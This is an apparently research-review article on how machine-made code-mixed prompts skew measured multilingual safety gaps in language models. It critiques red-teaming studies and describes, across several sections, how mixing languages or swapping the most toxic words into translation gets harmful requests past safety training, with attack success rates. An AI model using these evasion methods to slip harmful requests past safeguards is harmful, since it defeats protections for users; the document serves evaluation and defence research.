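# How synthetic code-mixing artifacts distort measured multilingual safety gaps

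## Code-mixed prompts, safety gaps and the faults of machine-made mixes

Code-mixing is the use of two or more languages within one sentence or conversation. Bilingual people do it in everyday talk, in text messages and on social media. Some writers use "code-switching" for changes of language between sentences and "code-mixing" for changes within a sentence, but much of the literature, including Mazumder and Anil's (2026) survey *A Two-Way Street*, treats the two terms as synonyms.

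People who mix languages with their friends will presumably do the same with a chatbot, so code-mixing matters for safety testing. Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots, to refuse requests for help with serious harm. Researchers test this training by sending harmful requests and counting how often the model gives an unsafe answer. In *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025) report that most safety training data is in English or Chinese, and they argue that safety tests should include the language patterns of real speakers, including code-mixing.

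Mixed text is scarce, though, so researchers often have a machine write it. *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (2026), a study of how to detect false answers, uses machine-mixed Hindi-English questions because it could not obtain naturally written ones. A prompt is synthetic if a translation system, a rule or a language model mixed it, and natural if a bilingual person wrote it the way they would write to a chatbot. If a model fails more often on synthetic prompts than on English ones, some of the extra failures may come from how the machine mixed the languages, and bilingual users would never encounter them. It is also possible that natural prompts elicit unsafe answers more easily than synthetic ones.

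### One sentence, mixed several ways

Bhat, Choudhury and Bali (2016), in *Grammatical Constraints on Intra-sentential Code-Switching*, work through a harmless example. The English sentence is "Saturday is boring from that perspective". The Hindi is "Shanivar neeras hai uss nazariye se", word for word "Saturday boring is that perspective from". An acceptable mix of the two is:

*Shanivar neeras hai from that perspective.*

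This sentence follows Hindi grammar, with the verb *hai* after the adjective rather than before it as in English. Linguists call the language that supplies a mixed sentence's grammar the matrix language, and the other the embedded language. Here Hindi is the matrix language, and English is the embedded language, contributing one phrase. In "Saturday is boring uss nazariye se", the roles are reversed.

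A machine can produce a mixed version of the Saturday sentence in three main ways. The simplest is to give a language model the sentence in both languages and ask it to merge them. Yoo, Yang and Lee (2024), in *Code-Switching Red-Teaming*, did this with 315 harmful prompts that already had human translations into nine languages. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o all ten versions of each prompt and a definition of code-switching, and asked for a single mixed version. The results contained 7.8 languages on average, more than a bilingual person would type. Given the Saturday pair, a model might return "Shanivar boring hai from that perspective" or something quite different, because a bare request to merge does not specify where to switch languages or which words to keep.

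Prompt instructions can constrain how a model mixes languages. In *Can Large Language Models Understand, Reason About, and Generate Code-Switched Text?*, Winata, Anugraha and colleagues (2026) compared four prompts: one asked for random replacement of up to half the text, one asked for natural-sounding mixing, and two also named the matrix language, whose grammar must stay intact. Native speakers found the output more natural when the matrix language was not English. The language pair also matters. Mazumder and Anil cite work in which ChatGPT wrote fluent Singlish, the mixed English of Singapore, but poor English-Tamil.

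Grammar-based generation relies less on chance. *GCM* (Rizvi, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2021) describes a toolkit of the same name that takes a sentence and its translation and links each word to its counterpart. The toolkit parses one of the two sentences into a tree of phrases and uses the word links to build the matching tree for the other. It then generates every mixed sentence that a chosen linguistic theory allows and samples from the results.

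The toolkit offers two theories. The equivalence constraint allows switches only where the structures of both languages match. Matrix-language theory allows phrases from the embedded language inside the matrix frame, but not lone function words such as determiners, prepositions and auxiliaries. Bhat and colleagues show that the two theories permit different versions of the Saturday sentence. Matrix-language theory permits "Shanivar neeras hai that perspective se", but the equivalence constraint rules it out because English needs a preposition before "that perspective" and the Hindi *se* comes after it. "Shanivar neeras hai that nazariye se" satisfies the equivalence constraint but violates matrix-language theory, because its only English word is the determiner "that".

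Even a single theory can yield different sentences in different programs. Kuwanto, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistics Theory Meets LLM*, combine the equivalence constraint with a language model: a program works out which words may switch, and the model then writes a sentence around some of them. The basic test looks at word order. A word and its translation fail if some other word stands before them in one language and after them in the other. In the Saturday pair "is boring" turns into "neeras hai", and "from" moves to the end as *se*, so the only pair that passes is Saturday/*Shanivar*. The lone "that", which the equivalence constraint allows in the version of Bhat and colleagues, fails this simpler test. (Kuwanto and colleagues loosen the test somewhat in practice.)

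The remaining method, which needs no theory of switching, starts with a finished sentence in one language and replaces some words or spans with translations. These can come from a machine translation system, a bilingual dictionary or the matching words of a parallel sentence. The translation dose is the number of separate spans the program replaces. *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* used a dictionary, kept Hindi as the matrix language and left pronouns, postpositions and other function words unchanged. With this method, the Saturday sentence can become "Saturday boring hai uss perspective se", which reads quite well. Starting from the English sentence and translating "boring" and "perspective" gives "Saturday is neeras from that nazariya", which reads less well. Verbs are harder to replace, and *Synthetic Data Generation and Joint Learning for Robust Code-Mixed Translation*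 (2024) leaves them out because Hindi's rich word forms often rule out a one-for-one swap.

Researchers can also compare human and machine versions. *HinGE* (2021), a Hindi-English dataset, contains mixed sentences written by people and the output of two rule-based systems that use Hindi as the matrix language.

### Four kinds of artifact

An artifact is a property that a synthetic prompt has because of how it was made, and that a natural prompt with the same intent would lack. Four kinds matter for safety tests, and a single prompt can have more than one.

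Machine-made mixes can switch languages where bilinguals would not. "Will tum come tomorrow?" replaces only the pronoun "you" with Hindi *tum*. In a study by Bhat and colleagues, five Hindi-English bilinguals gave this sentence an average of 1.8 out of 5 for likelihood of use. Their scores for most of the sentences varied a good deal, so one native speaker's judgment that a sentence is unnatural is weak evidence. Rizvi and colleagues say that sentences produced using the equivalence constraint, a grammatical theory of code-mixing, may be grammatical and still feel unnatural to bilinguals.

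**Translationese** is the wording and grammar typical of translated text, as opposed to text first written in the language. For example, a literal rendering of "I have a meeting on Saturday" is "Mere paas Saturday ko ek meeting hai", where *mere paas* copies the English "have" and *ek* copies the article "a". A Hindi speaker would more likely write "Saturday ko meri meeting hai". Both versions switch at the same word, so the fault is not in the choice of switch point. Two of the production routes are prone to translationese because they start from parallel translations. Bhat and colleagues found that their grammar models needed very literal sentence pairs, which the Google and Bing translators of 2016 could not supply even for short sentences. A linguist therefore translated 50 sentences by hand, keeping syntax and vocabulary as parallel as possible. This suits the algorithm but makes the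 wording of one language more like that of the other.

**Odd word choice.** Some words are too formal for the setting. Several judges in the same study objected to *neeras*, the word for "boring" in the Saturday sentence, because people mix languages in casual talk and *neeras* is formal. *From Human Judgements to Predictive Models* (Kodali, Goel and colleagues, 2024) gives "I do shodhkarya on code-mixing" as a sentence that is syntactically correct but unnatural. *Shodhkarya* is a proper Hindi word for research, but the version the paper calls acceptable keeps the English word: "main code-mixing par research karta hoon". Other words are in the wrong form or the wrong sense. In *Data Augmentation Techniques for Machine Translation of Code-Switched Texts* (Hamed, Habash and Vu, 2023), dictionary replacement on the Egyptian Arabic for "I want to try Italian food" inserted the English word "wanting"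 after the Arabic for "I". A dictionary that lists "light" only as the opposite of darkness would turn "a light lunch" into "a *roshni* lunch", where *roshni* means illumination.

**Loss of meaning.** Hindi *kal* means both "yesterday" and "tomorrow", and the verb usually shows which is meant. If a program translates *kal* in isolation, "Hum kal milenge" ("we will meet tomorrow") can become "Hum yesterday milenge", and a reader has to guess the meaning. Hamed and colleagues asked three bilingual annotators to rate how well they understood sentences produced by several methods. The average rating was at least "I can guess the meaning" for 65 percent of the sentences made by dictionary replacement, compared with 91 to 96 percent for the other methods. Meaning can also be lost when the grammar is correct. Yong and colleagues point out that machine translation often fails to preserve culture-specific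 harms. One of their examples of culture-specific offence is a fruit's name used as an insult. If a translator misses the insult, the translation will refer only to the fruit.

Simple measures of how much a sentence mixes languages do not detect these faults. The Code-Mixing Index, a common measure, rises with the share of words outside the dominant language. Kodali and colleagues computed it for three versions of their research sentence. The acceptable version scored 33.3, the *shodhkarya* version scored 20, and a garbled version ("main conduct research code-mixing par") scored 40. Because the acceptable version scored between the two bad ones, no single cut-off could separate it from both.

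### Attack success, refusals and the distortion

The attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of harmful prompts that get past a model's safety training. Studies differ on what they count as getting past. Yoo and colleagues count responses that contain unsafe content, using GPT-4o as the judge that labels each response. The refusal rate is the share of prompts that the model declines to answer. Yoo and colleagues count any response with a refusal phrase as a refusal, so a response that opens with an apology and then gives dangerous details counts as both a refusal and a successful attack. The two rates therefore need not add up to 100 percent, and researchers have to state which one they mean by "failure".

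The safety gap is the difference in failure rate between prompts in another language, or in a mix, and the same requests in English. (Yong and colleagues write of a "language gap", by which they mean the shortage of safety research on languages other than English.) Let r be the failure rate of one model on a fixed set of harmful intents, with one judge and one definition of failure. Then:

- synthetic gap = r(synthetic) − r(English)
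- natural gap = r(natural) − r(English)
- distortion = synthetic gap − natural gap = r(synthetic) − r(natural)

Suppose a model fails on 5 percent of the English prompts, 12 percent of the natural mixed ones and 20 percent of the synthetic ones. The synthetic gap is 15 points and the natural gap is 7, so the distortion is 8 points. The English rate does not affect the distortion, because it is subtracted in both gaps and cancels. A positive distortion means that synthetic prompts overstate the problem for bilingual people, and a negative one means that they understate it.

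The English rate cancels only if both gaps are measured against the same English prompts, so subtracting one study's gap from another's does not give the distortion. It also cancels only in differences, not in ratios such as "synthetic prompts double the gap". With the numbers above, the synthetic gap is about 2.1 times the natural one. If the English rate were 10 percent, the synthetic gap would be 5 times the natural one, although the distortion would still be 8 points.

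### Why the sign is not obvious

A model gives a harmful answer only if it understands what the prompt asks for and its safety training misses the harm. If u is the share of prompts the model understands and s is the share of those it refuses, the rate of harmful answers is roughly u × (1 − s). Artifacts can change either u or s.

Odd phrasing may keep a request from being recognised as harmful, which lowers s and raises the measured failures. Some evidence suggests that mixing itself has this effect. *Going PLACES* (2026), a study of safety in image generators, translated the non-English parts of human-written code-mixed prompts into English and ran both versions through two automatic safety classifiers. One classifier rated 5.27 percent of the prompts unsafe in English but safe when mixed, roughly a quarter of all the prompts it flagged in English. Because people wrote these prompts, the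 result suggests that natural mixing already weakens recognition somewhat. Only additional weakening caused by the oddities of machine-made mixes counts as distortion.

The model may also fail to understand an odd prompt, which lowers both u and the rate of harmful answers. Mixing languages reduces accuracy even on harmless tasks. In *Indi-RomCoM* (2026), a benchmark of such tasks in Indian languages and English, the older GPT-3.5-Turbo averaged 52.3 percent accuracy in English and 44.3 percent at the heaviest level of mixing.

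Formal wording may also work against the attacker by making harmful requests easier to detect. Yoo and colleagues built a second set of mixed prompts from a language model's translations instead of human ones. In their tests of May and June 2024, this set drew fewer unsafe answers from most models. They suppose that the machine translations used formal, direct words that models can easily detect, whereas the human translators used slang and jargon that describe the harm indirectly. This difference would raise s. The explanation is plausible, but they did not test it separately. GPT-4o did the mixing in both sets, so neither consists of natural prompts.

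Invented numbers show how these effects can combine:

| Prompts | Understood (u) | Refused if understood (s) | Harmful answers | Distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 90% | 90% | 9% | |
| Synthetic, harm harder to recognise | 90% | 80% | 18% | +9 points |
| Synthetic, request harder to understand | 60% | 90% | 6% | −3 points |
| Synthetic, wording more formal and direct | 90% | 95% | 4.5% | −4.5 points |
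| Synthetic, harder to recognise and to understand | 45% | 80% | 9% | 0 |

In the last row, the model understands half as many prompts as it does when they are natural, and misses the harm twice as often when it does understand, so the rate of harmful answers is the same as for natural prompts. The choice of failure rate matters just as much. If a study counted every unrefused prompt as a failure, and the model never refused a prompt it had not understood, the failure rate would be 19 percent for the natural prompts and 64 percent for those in the last row.

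## Safety gaps reported on machine-mixed prompts

Later papers often cite Yoo and colleagues for the claim that mixing languages gets harmful requests past a model's safety training. Yoo and colleagues sent their 315 mixed queries to ten models and reported attack success rates for six, none of which is current. They ran the commercial models in May and June 2024. Their results table also gives the rates for the same requests translated by humans into unmixed Javanese.

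| Model | English | Javanese | Mixed | Mixed minus English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 15.43% | 19.01% | 29.52% | 14.1 points |
| GPT-4o | 13.65% | 21.02% | 26.03% | 12.4 points |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 1.27% | 8.89% | 3.18% | 1.9 points |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 16.28% | 28.59% | 33.63% | 17.4 points |
| Qwen 1.5 (7B) | 20.45% | 41.11% | 46.74% | 26.3 points |
| Mistral (7B) | 18.13% | 37.17% | 43.17% | 25.0 points |
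| Average | 14.2% | 26.0% | 30.4% | 16.2 points |

Yoo and colleagues summarise the result as 46.7 percent more attacks than in English, which does not fit these numbers. The averages in the table rise from 14.2 percent in English to 30.4 percent on mixed prompts, an increase of about 114 percent. A 46.7 percent increase would give a mixed average of 20.8 percent. Even the two OpenAI models, which had the smallest relative increases, gave about 91 percent more unsafe answers. The main text does not derive the 46.7 percent figure. It may be an inverted ratio, since the English average is 46.7 percent of the mixed one, or Qwen's mixed rate (46.74 percent) misread as an increase. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026), another multilingual safety evaluation, repeats the figure as an increase over English.

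Much of the gap also appears without any mixing. The Javanese translations averaged 11.8 points above English, and the mixed prompts added another 4.4. That 4.4-point difference probably understates the effect of merging, because Javanese made up at most about a tenth of the mix and drew more unsafe answers on average than the other two single languages in the paper's table (Korean averaged 21.6 percent and Chinese 17.0). These rates don't show whether merging raised the unsafe rate because it mixed languages or because it mixed them badly.

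Claude 3 Sonnet is an exception. It gave about 10 unsafe answers to the mixed prompts, fewer than to the Chinese, Korean or Javanese translations; it gave about 42 to the Korean ones. Yoo and colleagues suspect that Anthropic had trained the Claude 3 models on many of the source prompts, which come mainly from an Anthropic dataset. If so, the model may have recognised the prompts from the English fragments left in the mix, though this is a guess.

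The increase in attack success also varies by kind of harm. For GPT-3.5, attack success on hate speech rose from zero in English to 7.6 percent on mixed prompts, and on bias from 2.0 to 17.1 percent. On non-violent crime it rose much less proportionally, from 24.3 to 30.5 percent. This difference may arise because hateful requests contain words that a model recognises more easily in English than in other languages. If so, the size of the gap for real users would depend on whether they switch languages at those words.

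### Would anyone write these prompts?

The nearly eight languages in an average query come from a set of ten that uses six scripts. English supplies 20.9 percent of the tokens (the word pieces a model reads), and each of the other languages supplies between 7.5 and 10.4 percent. Mixed like this, the Saturday sentence might become:

*Sabato 지루해 từ that mtazamo.*

The sentence takes one word each from Italian, Korean, Vietnamese, English and Swahili, and a typical query in the benchmark has two or three more languages than that. Hardly anyone could read the sentence, let alone write it to a chatbot. Because each language supplies just one word, the matrix language is also hard to identify.

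Yoo and colleagues address this objection briefly, writing that concerns about naturalness and quality are "mitigated by the inherent incompleteness of code-switching". They presumably mean that real mixed text is also irregular, so irregular machine text must be similar to it. But bilinguals reject some mixes, such as "Will tum come tomorrow?", so some mixes are worse than others. Yoo and colleagues also describe code-switching as requiring knowledge of all the languages involved, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it has no standard.

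A better defence is that an attacker doesn't care whether a prompt sounds natural. If a prompt that mixes eight languages gets past a model's safety training, that is a real weakness, and developers should want to know about it. However, Yoo and colleagues also claim that their test covers realistic use, in which people "may easily elicit undesirable responses" through their ordinary language habits, and that claim does depend on the prompts sounding natural.

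They support this with an experiment that varied the number of languages. They gave GPT-4o two, four, six, eight or ten parallel versions of each query, in every possible combination, and tested the resulting prompts on GPT-4o and Llama 3 (8B). Attack success was higher with two languages than with one, and it rose with the number of languages up to all ten.

The two-language result is the most relevant one for bilingual people, but it pools 45 pairs, only nine of which include English. The others include Thai-Bengali and Korean-Swahili, which few people mix. Yoo and colleagues name three pairs as common in everyday use (Mandarin-English, Vietnamese-English and Indonesian-English), but Indonesian is not among their ten languages. The pooled average could be high even if the nine English pairs were no worse than English alone. A separate result for those nine pairs would have been more informative.

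Some of the upward trend may likewise come from adding low-resource languages, in which models have had little training text. Three of the ten languages (Bengali, Swahili and Javanese) are low-resource, and at least one of them appears in 53 percent of the two-language combinations, 83 percent of the four-language ones and all of those with eight or more. Yoo and colleagues found separately that, with the number of languages fixed at six, attack success rose as the languages became lower in resources. Adding languages also creates more places for GPT-4o to switch awkwardly, and the experiment cannot separate the effect of awkward switches from that of the mixing itself.

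In *Multilingual Blending*, Song, Huang and colleagues (2025) moved even further from ordinary use by mixing languages in both the question and the answer, drawing on 55 source languages. They report that 67.23 percent of malicious queries bypassed GPT-3.5's safety training and 40.34 percent bypassed GPT-4o's, "far exceeding" the single-language baselines. The rates varied with the languages' word structure and family.

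The GPT-4o rate is well above the 26 percent reported by Yoo and colleagues, but the two studies use different prompts and measures of success, so the gap is weak evidence about which mix is more dangerous. The mixed answers also complicate the comparison. Composing in several languages at once is harder for a model than reading a mixed question, and its safety training may be weaker for that form of output. People who write half in Hindi and half in English don't usually ask for mixed answers.

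The findings have nonetheless been used as general evidence about code-mixing. *Code Mixologist* (2026), a guide to building code-mixed models, cites Yoo and colleagues when it calls mixing languages within sentences a "potent method" of circumventing safety filters. It attributes the weakness to "lexical dilution", which makes keyword-based defences less effective, and recommends adding code-mixed adversarial examples to safety training. The recommendation is reasonable, but if the examples come from the same kind of generator as the tests, a model could learn to refuse machine-made mixes and improve its score without becoming any safer for bilingual people.

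### One language at a time, mixed with English

Banerjee, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Attributional Safety Failures in Large Language Models under Code-Mixed Perturbations*, used prompts much closer to ordinary bilingual writing. Each one mixes English with a single other language, in a grammar-based mix with a ratio of 60 to 40. There are ten other languages, including Hindi, Bengali, Arabic and Spanish, and each serves as the matrix language for its own set. The models are small open ones with roughly four to eight billion parameters. One test set puts generic harmful questions into each cultural setting, and the other contains questions specific to a culture. The average attack success rates, from the study's 2025 preprint, are:

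| Model | Generic, English | Generic, mixed | Gap | Local, English | Local, mixed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| phi-4B | 9.2% | 67.6% | 58.4 points | 36.6% | 68.7% | 32.1 points |
| llama-3.1-8B | 27.8% | 49.1% | 21.2 points | 74.8% | 84.1% | 9.3 points |
| mistral-7B | 18.2% | 72.1% | 53.8 points | 74.2% | 84.7% | 10.5 points |

The abstract first reports the largest of these gaps, phi-4B's rise from 9 to 69 percent on the generic set (the table in the paper averages 67.6), then states that rates exceed 90 percent in settings such as Arabic and Hindi. Those higher rates come from llama-3.1-8B on the local set, where the English questions already succeeded 77 percent of the time for Arabic and 80 percent for Hindi, so the gaps are 14 and 13 points. For Russian, the same model's rate rose only from 90.9 to 91.3 percent.

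These prompts are closer to real use, but they still have faults. One Hindi-English example begins "In Hindi culture ke context mein", where English *in* and Hindi *mein* both mean "in", and a bilingual writer would normally use only one. In a Bengali-English example, "our environment" has become *amar environment*, which means "my environment". A grammar-based method with a fixed ratio therefore doesn't prevent such faults, though two examples can't show how common they are.

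The English and mixed sets also may not match one to one. On the generic set, every English rate is a multiple of 1/74, as expected with 74 questions per culture, but most of the mixed rates are not. Each question may have had several mixed versions, or some responses may be missing. The gap isolates the effect of mixing only if both rates cover the same requests.

The scoring method could also widen the gap. GPT-4o labeled each response harmful or not based on whether it violated norms of "cultural respect, safety, or neutrality". That standard is broad, and a yes-or-no label has no category for a confused response. In one answer that the study presents as harmful, the model glosses "vandalizing and damaging" with Hindi words that mean developing and impregnating. The English part of the answer is plainly objectionable, but the model handles the mixed language poorly. Answers in the mixed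 condition are also mixed, so the language of the question and the language of the answer change together, as in the work of Song and colleagues.

### Words that lose their influence

Banerjee and colleagues use integrated gradients to try to explain why the models fail. This method estimates how much each input word contributed to the output. It moves from a neutral input to the real prompt in small steps and adds up how strongly the output responds to each word along the way. They then rank the words by this estimate and give each a value of 1 divided by its rank. A word's "saliency drift" is its value in the English prompt minus its counterpart's value in the mixed prompt.

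If a harmful word ranks first in English and fourth in the code-mixed prompt, its drift is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. A fall from tenth to fortieth gives only 1/10 − 1/40 = 0.075, so the measure mostly reflects changes among the most influential words.

Harmful words lost a lot of influence in prompts that drew a safe answer in English but a harmful one when code-mixed. They lost little when both versions drew harmful answers or both drew safe ones. In the study's worked example, which compares raw scores, Hindi *nuksan* ("damage") scored 0.33, against 0.92 for its English equivalent, while the harmless word "sites" stayed at about 0.5. Banerjee and colleagues conclude that the models no longer detect the harmful intent. However, the two questions in the example do not fully match, because the discussion lists "waste" among the most influential words of the English question, while the mixed question,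 which is about historical sites, has no word for waste.

Even with perfect pairs, the analysis could not separate the effect of code-mixing from the effect of artifacts. *Nuksan* might lose influence because the sentence changes language, because the surrounding grammar is odd, or because the model processes romanised Hindi poorly. All three would produce a positive drift, as would a failure to understand the word, which has nothing to do with safety training. To isolate the effect of artifacts, researchers would have to run the same analysis on natural code-mixed prompts with the same intent and compare the two drifts.

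The study's abstract also reports that translating the mixed prompts into English recovers roughly 80 percent of the safety lost to mixing. This suggests that most of the harmful content survives in the mixed prompts, since translation couldn't restore content that was no longer there. But translation removes both the mixing and the awkward phrasing, so the result does not show which of them caused the failures.

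In a more relevant experiment, Banerjee and colleagues replaced a few words in the English prompts with translations and asked the model for a mixed-language answer. In one version they replaced the most toxic words, which they found by deleting each word in turn and measuring how far an automatic toxicity score fell. In the other they replaced words of low to moderate toxicity.

Replacing the toxic words produced far fewer harmful answers than the full mix. For mistral-7B in Bengali, attack success was 64 percent with the full mix, 28 percent with one toxic word replaced and 18 percent with two, which is close to the 20 percent for plain English. In Spanish, the rates were 76, 51 and 39 percent. When the less toxic words were replaced, attack success averaged 64 to 65 percent across the ten languages, compared with 72 percent for the full mix.

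Banerjee and colleagues infer that a linguistically valid mix is more dangerous than arbitrary word replacement. If they are right, crude synthetic prompts would understate the risk to bilingual people. But the same results could also mean that most of the gap between English and the full mix can be produced without anything resembling natural code-mixing. Mistral's English average was 18 percent, and replacing a handful of ordinary words, with no attention to grammar, reproduced about 86 percent of that gap.

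Neither reading is secure, because the conditions differ in more than grammar. The full mix translates a much larger share of the words, and its matrix language is not English. Some replacements also changed the meaning. *Pagol*, the Bengali word that replaced "psychopaths", means mad people, and the model answered with an account of people who pretend to be mad. In another example, the model mistook *bhoy* ("fear") for part of the name of a devotional gathering. The design as described also lacks a condition that pairs an unaltered English question with a request for a mixed answer, which would show how much of the effect comes from that request.

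### Text that people wrote themselves

According to the abstract, the effects hold on "real-world social media traces" as well as on synthetic data. This would be the study's most important result for bilingual users, because people wrote the text. However, the abstract does not describe how the team chose the posts or what English versions they compared them with, so it is weak evidence for the claim. If the team picked posts for their toxicity, rates of harmful answers would be high in any language, and if the English versions were made by machine, they would have artifacts of their own. Even well-matched posts would only approximate natural prompts, because a post to friends is not a request to a chatbot.

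*Going PLACES* provides human-written prompts for comparison, though they are for image generators and not chatbots. ShieldGemma, one of the study's two safety classifiers, rated over 90 percent of the prompts safe in either English or mixed form, and rated 2.13 percent unsafe in English but safe when mixed. That share is far smaller than the gaps of 50 points, but it doesn't refute them, because a classifier that flags few prompts in English can miss only a few when they are mixed, and a missed flag is not the same as an unsafe answer. The English versions came from Google Translate, so the English side of this study is partly synthetic.

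### Tests from 2026

Newer benchmarks mostly use realistic language pairs, but machines still write many of the prompts. *SpeechJBB* (2026), a test of models that take spoken input, used a language model to merge a text and its translation, instructed only to mix both languages. *TukaBench* (2026), which covers African languages, gave an eight-billion-parameter model three examples per language to imitate. Native speakers either wrote the examples or spot-checked AI-written ones. This ties the style of the mix more closely to real usage than a bare request to merge does, but it doesn't guarantee that every new prompt is as good as the examples. *TukaBench* also runs prompts fully in the target language with the same settings, so it can separate the effect of mixing from that of the other language, which a comparison with English alone cannot do. Cohere Labs' *Mix, Fine-Tune, Break* adds manual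 validation of the generated prompts.

Jamil and Rafi (2026), in *Code-Switching as a Safety Failure Mode in Large Language Models*, tested seven models on English, a mix of English and Roman Urdu (Urdu in Latin letters), and Roman Urdu alone. The models were consistently worse at detecting safety problems in both non-English conditions, and they did worst on passive suicidal ideation, a wish to be dead without a plan to act on it. Because detection also worsened on unmixed Roman Urdu, spelling may account for part of what looks like an effect of mixing. Instruction-tuned models and models capable of step-by-step reasoning declined less. Yoo and colleagues likewise found that larger versions of the open models gave fewer harmful answers to mixed prompts.

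Both findings make it risky to assume that the gaps reported in 2024 and 2025 apply to current systems. There appear to be no published refusal results on code-mixed prompts for the frontier models of October 2026, such as GPT-6, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4, though their developers may have run such tests. The closest published results are from *TukaBench*, which includes Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model from 2025.

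## How native speakers rate machine-made code-mixing

Synthetic prompts can stand in for natural ones more reliably when they resemble what bilingual people would write. Several research teams have asked native speakers how natural machine-made mixes of harmless text sound. Zeng (2024), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Code-Mixed Data Augmentation in Sentiment Analysis*, had GPT-4 write new sentences in the style of real social media comments, and native speakers judged them alongside real ones. The other three teams in the table had machines mix existing sentences.

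| Study | Mixed with English | Sentences rated | Raters | Naturalness scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winata and colleagues | 12 languages, four of them in two scripts | Four versions of 100 questions in each language | 17 in all, only one for nine of the languages | 1 to 5 |
| Hamed and colleagues | Egyptian Arabic | 1,200 | Three, who each rated every sentence | 1 to 5 |
| Kuwanto and colleagues | Hindi, Tamil, Malayalam | 2,700 in each language | Three per sentence | 1 to 3 |
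| Zeng | Spanish, Malayalam | 200 Spanish, 400 Malayalam | Two for Spanish, one for Malayalam | Share judged natural |

### Whose grammar the mix follows

CodeMixQA, a benchmark that Winata and colleagues published in January 2026, is the study with the most languages. They had GPT-5.2 code-mix 1,000 English trivia questions under four instructions, and their raters did not know which instruction had produced each sentence. They also tested eleven models on the questions and scored the answers with F1, an accuracy measure, on a scale from 0 to 100.

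| Version of the question | Naturalness (1–5) | Meaning preserved (1–5) | Models' average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English original | | | 16.9 |
| Random switching | 3.53 | 4.27 | 14.5 |
| Natural-sounding mix | 3.68 | 4.22 | 14.6 |
| Mix that keeps English grammar | 2.99 | 3.98 | 14.9 |
| Mix that keeps the other language's grammar | 3.88 | 4.45 | 14.4 |

Raters preferred the other language's grammar to English grammar in all 16 combinations of language and script. The published mean of 3.88 looks slightly too low, because the 16 scores behind it average 4.01. In one example, a question about the name of a kibbutz where the singer Simon Le Bon lived, the version with Hindi grammar scored 5 and the version with English grammar scored 1. The English-grammar version contains the phrase "the kibbutz that Simon Le Bon ne 1978 mein live kiya tha on", which switches from English to a Hindi verb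 phrase and back to English for a stranded "on".

The raters' comments help explain such scores. In French, the model often switched languages for a single preposition, article, pronoun or auxiliary, which French-English bilinguals rarely do. In Korean, it switched inside compounds, as in "recreational 수학" for "recreational mathematics". In Spanish, sentences scored well if the whole clause followed the grammar of one language, whether English or Spanish, and badly if it mixed the two grammars, as in "In which año did". The Spanish comments therefore suggest that English grammar is not a fault in itself.

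The raters may partly prefer less mixing. The kibbutz question that scored 5 is ordinary Hindi apart from the name and the word "kibbutz", and a Spanish question that scored 5 has no English beyond two titles. A research team that kept only the most natural-sounding prompts could therefore end up with prompts that hardly mix languages.

Scores can also be compared more reliably within a language than between languages. Mixes with English grammar averaged 4.38 in Hindi (in its own script) and 1.09 in French, but different people rated them, and the French raters seem to have been harsher. They scored one sentence 1 for naturalness and 5 for meaning, although a 1 for naturalness is supposed to mean that a reader cannot reliably understand the text. Toba Batak, an Indonesian language, had only one rater, whose average scores for naturalness and meaning were nearly identical under all four instructions,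 which suggests that the rater did not separate the two.

The scale measures fluency, so a high score does not mean that people write this way. Hindi mixes scored higher in the native Devanagari script than in Latin letters (4.93 against 4.54 with Hindi grammar), even though the raters said that Latin letters dominate in casual messages.

### The mixes that models handle best

Winata and colleagues report that mixing lowered the models' scores by roughly 11 percent, but the averages in the table imply a drop of 13.5 percent, from 16.9 to about 14.6. The models did best on mixes with English grammar, which the raters liked least. Winata and colleagues call this a fundamental trade-off.

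If they are right, the mixes easiest for a model may be the least like real use. This matters for safety tests that start from English prompts and insert foreign words. The English frame could make both the request and its harm easier to recognise, and we can't tell from the trade-off alone which effect is larger.

The evidence for the trade-off is thin, however. Scores with the two grammars differ by only 0.5 points, and most of that difference comes from OpenAI's two GPT-OSS models, which scored 2 and 3 points higher with English grammar. Across the other nine models, the average difference is less than 0.1 points, and Llama 3.3 scored 1.3 points higher with the other language's grammar. Some of the questions labeled as mixed also contained no mixing. In one published Chinese example, the version with English grammar is the original English question. If this happened often, the English-grammar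 condition would look easier than it is.

Winata and colleagues also report that denser mixing was associated with greater robustness. They measure density with a version of the Code-Mixing Index that adds the number of words outside the dominant language to the number of language switches, then divides by the total word count. "Shanivar neeras hai from that perspective" has three words in each language and one switch, so it scores (3 + 1) / 6 = 0.67. "Saturday boring hai uss perspective se" also has three words in each language but switches three times, so it scores (3 + 3) / 6 = 1.

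English grammar gave the densest mixes in seven of the twelve languages, with scores between 0.60 and 0.76. Hamed and colleagues found that mixed sentences in informal interviews with Egyptian bilinguals averaged the equivalent of 0.42 on this scale. Mixing habits differ between language pairs, but the lower figure is some further reason to doubt that the densest mixes resemble real ones.

The four versions of a question differ in grammar as well as density, so density may not be what helps the models. In Hindi, the mixes with Hindi grammar were denser (0.54 against 0.35). In the native script, the models also scored slightly higher on these mixes (15.3 against 14.8), and the rater found them more natural. The Hindi results are therefore consistent with a benefit from density, but they contradict the trade-off between naturalness and performance.

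### Grammatical rules and real examples

Ratings of Egyptian Arabic-English mixes support Rizvi and colleagues' warning that grammatical sentences can still feel unnatural. Hamed and colleagues produced eight mixed versions of each of 150 Egyptian Arabic sentences, using dictionaries, aligned translations, two grammatical theories and methods that learn from real mixed text. Their rating scale covered use as well as fluency. A 1 meant that the rater couldn't imagine people mixing this way, a 3 meant natural but rare, and a 5 meant natural and very frequent.

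The learned methods did best. Back-translation ranked first. For this method, the team trained a translation system, partly on transcripts of real speech, to turn English into mixed Arabic-English. The second-best method learned from the same transcripts which words bilinguals tend to switch. Methods based on the two grammatical theories came next, ahead of random replacement and dictionary replacement. All three raters gave a score of 2 ("weird, but who knows") to one sentence that the equivalence constraint allows.

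Some of the weakness comes from the software. The GCM toolkit was used to apply the theories, but its output sometimes violated their rules, for example by including a lone English "in" where matrix-language theory forbids it. The ratings therefore test the programs as well as the theories. This is still the relevant test for a benchmark, because its prompts also come from a program.

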